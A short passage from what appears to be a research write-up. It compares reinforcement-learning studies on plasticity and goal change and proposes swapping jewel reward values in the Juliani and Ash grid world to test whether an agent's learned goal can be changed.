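| Study | Changed or restored plasticity | Changed the rewarded goal | Tested preferences in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Young | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* | Yes | No | No |
| Nikishin and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Juliani and Ash | Yes | No | No |

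With a small change, the grid world that Juliani and Ash used to test plasticity could test whether an agent's goal can change. Their agents earn a point for each blue jewel and lose one for each red jewel. Between rounds, the researchers rearranged the pixels or changed the mazes, but never the value of the jewels. The new test would swap those values.

Brown and Young come closest, and their code and data are public, so other researchers could measure and restore plasticity before the second stage. They would need either a remedy that works with PPO or a different algorithm.
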